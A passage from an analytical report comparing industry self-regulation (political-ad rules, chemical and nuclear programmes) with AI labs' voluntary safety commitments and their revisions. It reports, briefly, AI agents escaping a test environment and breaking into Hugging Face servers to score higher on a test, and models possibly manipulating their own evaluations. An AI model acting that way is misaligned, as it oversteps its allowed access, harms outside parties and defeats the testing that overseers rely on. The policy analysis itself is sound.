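| Washington: detailed records of political ads | Announced a ban, ran some ads, paid in 2018 and 2021 | Announced a ban, ran some ads, paid in 2018 and is contesting $35.2 million | Paid in 2020, after its worldwide ban |
| Canada: public registry for the 2019 election | Withdrew | Complied | Paused its ads and planned to resume with a registry |
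| EU, DSA: archive of all ads | Keeps one | Keeps one | Keeps one, but the Commission fined it over the defects |
| EU, TTPA: disclosure and limits on targeting for political ads | Withdrew | Withdrew | Does not allow political ads in the EU |

The companies stopped selling political ads only when the law applied to political ads alone. Those ads bring in so little money that dropping them costs Google and Meta less than rebuilding their systems. The DSA requires an archive of all ads, and no large platform has stopped selling ads in Europe to avoid it. Which ads a law covers probably matters more than how strict it is, though four cases are too few to be sure.

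The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the law. Google's business is built differently from Facebook's, so it may have withdrawn from Canada more because of how its auctions work than because of its attitude to regulation. In Washington, three unusually persistent people asked for records, and without them the state might never have discovered how little the companies were disclosing.

The voluntary rules were never free of legal pressure either. Facebook faced the threat of the Honest Ads Act as well as laws already in force. According to the Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion, Meta created the Ad Library to comply with disclosure laws in several places. If so, legal duties explain some of what Meta claims credit for as going beyond the law.

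No one has used the same method to measure how well a platform detected undeclared political ads before and after a law took effect. In the closest comparison available, Meta caught about as small a share of undeclared political ads in the EU in early 2024, with the DSA in force, as it had worldwide in 2020 and 2021. But the two figures come from studies of different advertisers, and the DSA does not require Meta to identify political ads. The DSA gave researchers the archive they needed to find Meta's mistakes, but there is no sign that Meta made fewer of them.

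## How far does the advertising record apply to AI labs?

The advertising record is a good guide to lab promises about catching misuse by customers, and a poorer guide to promises about a lab's own tests. Most differences between the industries make lab promises less reliable than ad rules, mainly because outsiders see less of what a lab does and a lab can lose more by keeping its word. For comparison, US chemical companies ran a voluntary programme without penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies did. Nuclear power companies backed their programme with inspections, insurance and a regulator, and seem to have done much better.

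| | Political-ad rules | Lab safety promises | Are lab promises more or less reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must behave | Mostly outside advertisers | The lab itself for tests and security, its customers for misuse | More, for tests and security |
| What outsiders can see | Published ads | Released models, and whatever the lab reports about its tests and security | Less |
| How often the promise comes up | Millions of ads | A few model releases | Easier to keep, but harder to confirm |
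| What a breach costs | Usually one unlabelled ad | Possibly severe and irreversible harm | Less, because there is so little room for error |
| What pulls against the promise | A little revenue, and the cost of staff and systems | A race between labs over their main product | Less |

### Whose conduct the promise covers

A lab should be able to test its own models more easily than Meta can catch political ads that advertisers haven't declared. The lab loses this advantage when it promises to stop customers from misusing a model, because they can disguise what they want or open new accounts, as the anonymous advertisers in Hungary did.

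But platforms also broke promises about their own conduct. X itself left about 98% of the revenue out of its file of political ads, and Facebook withdrew ads it had promised to keep for seven years. These failures are more comparable to a lab skipping tests it promised to run than Facebook's 22% recall is.

A lab may also struggle to tell whether a model has reached the threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic based its original policy on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that these thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk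 was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic says it added the safeguards whenever it was unsure, but a less cautious lab could decide they weren't needed without technically breaking its promise.

The model being tested may also make the test less reliable. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its own systems, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A lab whose model manipulated its tests would face something like Meta's problem with disguised ads, even though no outsider was trying to deceive it.

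### What outsiders can see

Anyone can open Meta's Ad Library and look for ads that Meta should have labelled. Labs run their tests and guard their model weights in private, which makes their promises less reliable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies only on what they had disclosed. Eleven got zero for model weight security, though a company with excellent security could get a zero if it hadn't made that information public.

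Labs have a better reason for secrecy than platforms do. Publishing full details of a lab's defences would help thieves, and doing the same for its tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons might help terrorists. The usual solution is to let a few trusted experts see what the public can't. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, finds that several technical methods of proving how a company runs its models mean little unless a trusted third party verifies the results. The industry could set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories to do this, though in the study's terms that would no longer be pure self-regulation.

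The best reply is that outsiders can test the models themselves. Once a lab releases a model, researchers can look for weak safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from it. But they can't test a model that the lab uses only internally, and a lab can close their accounts, as Facebook did to the NYU researchers. Anthropic has also promised outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances, with few or no redactions. However, Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and in February it said that its current models did not yet require a review.

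### A few releases against millions of ads

Le Pochat and colleagues could estimate Facebook's error rate because they had nearly 190,000 of its decisions. A lab may release only a handful of major models in a year. Suppose a lab has a one in five chance of skipping a promised test on each release. The chance that it skips none in five releases is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Outsiders would need many more releases to tell it apart from a lab that never skips a test, and by then the lab may have changed its policy. A promise to withhold a dangerous model gives outsiders even fewer cases to check, because it applies only when a model fails a test.

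A promise is easier to keep when it covers few decisions. Meta has to automate most of its ad reviews, whereas a lab can assign a team of experts to each model. A lab is therefore more likely than a platform to get any one decision right, but outsiders will have less evidence of whether it did. Promises about misuse are closer to the advertising case, because a lab has to enforce them every time someone uses the model. Researchers could measure the lab's error rate much as they measured Meta's if they had the data.

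### What a breach costs

One unlabelled ad rarely does much damage, but a campaign of them can. Calabrese and Müller describe Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, unexpectedly won the first round. His success was linked to a TikTok ad campaign with opaque funding. TikTok bans political ads, but it neither labelled nor removed these, and Romania cancelled the election. Romania could hold the vote again, but nobody could undo a pandemic started with the help of an AI model.

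A lab could keep its promises much more faithfully than Meta or X and still not be reliable enough. Missing only one undeclared political ad in 100 would be an extremely good result for a platform, but the same failure rate would be too high for a lab trying to avoid releasing catastrophically dangerous models.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that having more to fear will make AI labs try harder than the platforms did. When a chatbot invents facts, its maker loses customers, so competition encourages labs to fix the problem. Preventing a rare disaster attracts few customers, and a disaster would damage every lab's reputation, so a careless lab can save the cost of precautions while its competitors share the consequences. The threat of lawsuits helps only up to a point, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Trout has a commercial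 interest, as an employee of an AI insurance company who recommends compulsory insurance, but the history of nuclear power supports the point about shared reputation.

Voluntary commitments could fail even if every lab had good intentions. Suppose six labs each develop a similar dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one lab releases its model. The chance that someone makes a harmful mistake rises with the number of people who can act alone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

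### Ad revenue and the race between labs

Meta and Google can give up political ads at little cost, but a lab that withholds a model may lose customers to its competitors. This difference probably makes lab promises less reliable to a greater degree than the other four do.

Anthropic has already changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because of competition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development in some circumstances. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments"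 and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

Anthropic defends the change on safety grounds. It argues that if one careful lab paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but any lab could use the same argument to justify almost any release. The platforms never had an equivalent excuse, because Google would not have made elections less honest by checking its advertisers while Meta didn't.

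Companies sometimes adopt or keep safeguards despite commercial pressure. Google went on verifying its advertisers at considerable cost, and Anthropic says it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. But both companies could keep selling their main product while they did this, whereas a lab can't sell a model it has withheld.

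### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The chemical industry began regulating itself long before the platforms did, and US law had already produced good data for judging the results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, which committed every member to ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members had to reduce their waste but could choose by how much. They assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and for at least the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

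*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. Factories had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 of them from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

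Members were more polluting than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study found no evidence that the programme helped and only tentative evidence that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully pointed to cleaner factories even if the programme had not caused the improvement, much as Meta could point to the 96% of political ads that advertisers declared.

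King and Lenox feared that the programme could act as a "smoke screen", because membership made careless companies look like careful ones and so reduced the pressure on them to improve. The 16 companies that all made the same promises in Seoul could benefit in the same way.

Later research on pollution was more damning. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the study cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so that increase equals roughly four years of cuts. The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Comparisons over the same period suggest that members had fewer, although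 the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method.

The association later required outside certification and created a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says it responded constructively to the study after some resistance, and that newer research suggested the changes had helped. However, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification, which began in 2005, had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

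Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But certification may also have checked the wrong thing. The original codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results, and an inspector can confirm that a procedure exists without learning whether it works. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a lab had run every test in its safety framework, even if those tests would never have revealed a dangerous model.

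Responsible Care is only one programme, and researchers disagree about whether voluntary pollution schemes in general work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or even counterproductive.

### Why nuclear power did better

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20, many of them from other power companies, inspected each site every two years in a process that took five to six weeks. INPO graded each site from one (best) to five, and once a year its president revealed all the grades to the companies' 26 chief executives in a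 private room. An executive whose plant had received a four had to explain the grade on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums for plants with good grades.

INPO could also call on the government. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, where employees had been sleeping on the job. The federal regulator ordered a shutdown, INPO harshly criticised the plant's managers, and several top executives lost their jobs.

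Over the following decades, plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the government regulated the plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections were not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Even so, Rees considered INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*. King and Lenox attribute much of the difference between INPO and Responsible Care to what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a government agency that could punish companies that did not cooperate.

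INPO kept its grades from the public, whereas an ad library is open to anyone. But INPO's inspectors understood what they were inspecting, and they could take serious problems to someone with the power to close a plant. Anyone can find Meta's mistakes in its ad library, but in most of the US they can only complain about them.

Like nuclear companies, frontier labs are few, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But labs lack some advantages that nuclear power had. In a presentation about INPO, James Ellis noted that nuclear utilities served different regions and competed less than companies in other industries, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets. Labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles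 INPO.

It also took an accident to get the nuclear companies to work together. A 1975 law had already made them share the cost of major accidents, but Trout points out that they did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the one at Three Mile Island.

### Five questions to ask of a promise

The experience of all three industries suggests five questions to ask of any voluntary commitment:

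1. Is it specific? Responsible Care demanded "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so almost any company could comply. The White House commitments had a similar weakness. Labs promised to reward people who reported flaws, but an independent researcher told Transformer that a scheme could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply.
2. Can outsiders check it? They need enough access and expertise to find a breach, whether they are members of the public or appointed inspectors.
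3. Is it cheap to keep? Twitter's ban on political ads cost it very little, so the ban revealed little about what the company would do under pressure.
4. Does a breach have consequences? Nuclear executives could lose their jobs, while chemical companies faced only gentle pressure from their peers.
5. Can the company change it alone? X's new owner could end Twitter's ban without asking anyone.

The table applies these questions to one promise from each industry.

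| Question | Meta: keep a public library of US political ads | A lab: withhold a model that fails a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Yes, it covers seven years and set details for each ad | Only if the lab names the test, the pass mark and who decides |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, since they can search the library but can't easily see what is missing | Hardly, since they depend on the lab to report the result |
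| Is it cheap to keep? | Yes | No |
| Does a breach have consequences? | Few, except where disclosure laws apply | Few until someone is harmed |
| Can the company change it alone? | Yes | Yes |

Meta's promise does badly on the last two questions, but Meta has kept its US ad library running since 2018, probably mainly because it costs little. That can change quickly. Google closed its European archive because new legal duties had made political ads more trouble than they were worth.

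A promise to withhold a model does worse on the first three questions, so it depends more on the other two. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, and disputes the common view that nobody can enforce such promises. A lab would have trouble defending itself in court if it had released a model that failed the lab's own test. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victims would have to prove what caused it. A voluntary standard can also help the defendant. King and Lenox noted that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A vague promise might therefore protect a lab in court more than it restrains the lab beforehand.

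Labs can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes are reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 exactly which tests would be useful. But some observers thought the May 2025 revision weakened the policy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require labs to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements make it harder for a lab to abandon its framework altogether, though the lab still writes much of its content.

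Some commitments in Anthropic's current policy apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition is meant to make restraint easier, since a lab would have less to lose by withholding a model if its competitors were holding back too. But to be confident of that, a lab would have to know what tests its competitors had run and what they had found, and at present it can learn little about either unless they choose to tell it.

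## How have AI labs kept their promises so far?

The leading AI labs have usually published what they promised to publish, though sometimes late. Their promises about testing and security are much harder to check, because nearly all the evidence comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it cannot make a model safe enough. In 2026, however, OpenAI interrupted training after a security breach, and Anthropic did so on its own initiative. New laws have started to turn the labs' safety frameworks into legal duties.

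### The accord that platforms and labs both signed

Meta, Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly made one promise about AI, the 2024 accord on deceptive election content. At a security conference in Munich, they agreed to take "reasonable precautions" to prevent AI tools from being used to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Twenty companies announced the accord, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27.

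They made eight pledges: to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content, respond to it, share what they learned with each other, publish their policies, work with outside experts and educate voters.

The Brennan Center looked at three chances the companies had to report their progress. About 85% replied to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September, and only 12 of the 27 answered the center's request in December. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times, while Meta, X and Anthropic missed at least one.

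On average, the companies' reports addressed about two thirds of the pledges. This figure measures what the companies discussed rather than what they did, and the center accepted their claims without checking them against other evidence. It also excused companies from pledges that made no sense for them. Arm, which designs computer chips, did not need a policy on deceptive posts, for example. Many answers still had little substance. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation without describing anything it had contributed.

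One of the eight pledges was to be transparent with the public, so a company that said nothing failed to keep the accord, even if it did useful work.

The center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This is weak evidence that the accord worked, since nobody knows how much deceptive content the companies stopped, and robocalls imitating candidates still reached voters.

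The accord also covered only the 2024 elections, so it could lapse without any company breaking it. In June 2026 Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked technology companies to commit to it for future elections, label AI content and publish regular transparency reports.

### Labels on AI-made political ads

Google and Meta had already made a narrower promise about election ads on their platforms. Since November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic AI-generated or altered depictions of people and events. Meta introduced a similar rule in January 2024. Both exempt trivial edits, such as cropping a picture or correcting its colours.

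Both rules depend on the advertiser's honesty, as the rules on declaring political ads do, and an advertiser who doesn't declare an ad as political is never asked about AI. The Hungarian group NEM ran its AI-generated videos as undeclared ads, so the labelling rule could do little until Meta recognised them as political. Meta's newer automated detection reduces the reliance on advertisers, but Meta applies it only to ads in the political category.

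Nobody seems to have audited what share of AI-made political ads carry the label. Such an audit would be difficult. Researchers in Cyprus could find undeclared political ads by searching for candidates' names, but searching an ad library doesn't show whether someone used AI to make a video.

### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed that July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators that a company either met or didn't. For example, they split a commitment to research AI's risks to society into four indicators, covering trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection.

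The researchers used only what each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside tests. Two of them scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. The two agreed on 76% of the decisions and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
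| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score is between 52% and 54%, depending on which part of the paper is used. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

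Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators.) Only Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

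All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising.

### Why silence scores zero

A company got zero on an indicator if the researchers found no documents or only inadequate ones. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. A company that kept every promise but published only what it had promised to could therefore score as little as 23%.

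A score of zero is fair for public reporting, because a company that doesn't report has broken its promise. Even OpenAI missed two of those seven indicators, because it did not adequately report its model's limitations or the uses it was suited to. Labs have good reason to keep some details of weight security secret, so a zero there is much weaker evidence of a broken promise. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

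The method also makes some companies look better than they should. Companies that made no audio or video models got full marks for watermarking them, which was worth four of the 30 points. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

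A published document doesn't show how well the company did the work either. OpenAI got the points for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower said. Both accounts can be true, because the study measured whether OpenAI tested its models, while the whistleblower was criticizing the way it tested them.

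The scores are good evidence that most companies gave the public too little information to check their promises, but weak evidence of how many promises the companies broke.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they came with a deadline. Signatories without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the days before the summit.

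xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models and not to the ones it was selling. It said it would produce a revised version within three months, but took about six.

Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, so by that count at least four still had no framework a year after the deadline. Several signatories, such as Samsung and IBM, were not building the most capable models, and a missing framework matters less at those companies than at a leading lab.

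Publishing a framework is a low bar. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, graded seven companies on their safety practices more broadly. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. The institute probably grades strictly because of its views, but its ranking is similar to the one Wang and colleagues produced by a different method.

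### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitments also asked companies to publish safety reports for significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and risks, until 16 April. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

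A safety report is most useful before people start using the model. The delay was only three weeks, but people were using the model throughout, and calling the release experimental did not reduce the risk.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House text gives that argument some support. Wang and colleagues explain that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Each lab decides for itself whether a model qualifies, much as Google and Meta each decided what counted as a political ad.

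Transformer reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

### How labs have rewritten their frameworks

AI labs have both tightened and loosened their safety frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added large-scale manipulation of people by a model to the risks its framework covers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has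 met them.

Anthropic has kept the most detailed public record of its changes. In October 2024 it reported several breaches of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these breaches posed minimal risk. It also rewrote some of the rules it had broken. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush.

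Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these lapses, because outsiders could hardly have discovered them. The platforms rarely disclosed their own lapses. Facebook, for instance, did not publicly report the 2019 fault in its ad library.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 was harder to defend. When it introduced its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, it also narrowed the threats their security measures had to withstand. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an employee with the skill to steal a model is one of the more plausible threats to a lab.

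The rewrite of February 2026 went much further:

| | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A model can double the pace of AI progress |
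| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later models, mostly undefined | A public list of goals, which are not binding |

The pause pledge was always weaker than many people thought. The exception for competitors was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

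Anthropic gave two reasons for the change besides competition and its ambiguous thresholds: the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought it more honest to change the policy.

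Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to see the risk reports as a real improvement, particularly because the reports cover models that Anthropic uses internally. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

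On 10 February, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, but the change removed its obligation to make such a case next time.

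thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some now consider labs' safety promises worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. What it gave up was a promise about future models, and it did so before the promise had ever forced it to stop.

Later revisions added some checks. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body meant to protect the company's mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also given its staff more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy. In April 2026 it also announced that it had achieved two of its published safety goals, including the launch of several ambitious security research projects. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress, so outsiders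 can confirm little more than that it claims to have met them.

### OpenAI's breach and the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information that would help them score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

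That month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They were in a good position to know, and their statement supports Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause pledge.

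OpenAI brought in METR, an outside body, to investigate the breach and let it publish a detailed report in late August. That is more than Facebook offered the NYU researchers.

On 9 October, however, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

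The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to preserve the ability to monitor its AI. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

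Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. A lab has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. But the dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators depend on staff willing to answer awkward questions, and some staff may now say less for fear of losing their jobs.

### Anthropic's delay

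On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and a better-behaved model first.

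Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models as well. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

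Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but the effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so it still makes much of the progress it otherwise would have.

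The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that, if it applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

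Amodei wants all US labs to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland welcomed the idea but thought a longer wait would be better. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

The delay could have hurt Anthropic even if it barely slowed AI progress, because a company can lose customers in six weeks even when the technology is set back only days. But investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, if investors reward caution, labs may have less to lose by slowing down than they fear.

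The delay is also poor evidence that labs keep their promises, because Anthropic had not promised it. The company had abandoned its pledge to pause nine months earlier, then added a line in April clarifying that it could still choose to pause. The delay was arguably more cautious than its policy required. The public learned of the delay only after it had begun and can't easily confirm that no pretraining took place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

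### From published frameworks to legal duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, but the state can now take a lab to court for ignoring its own framework.

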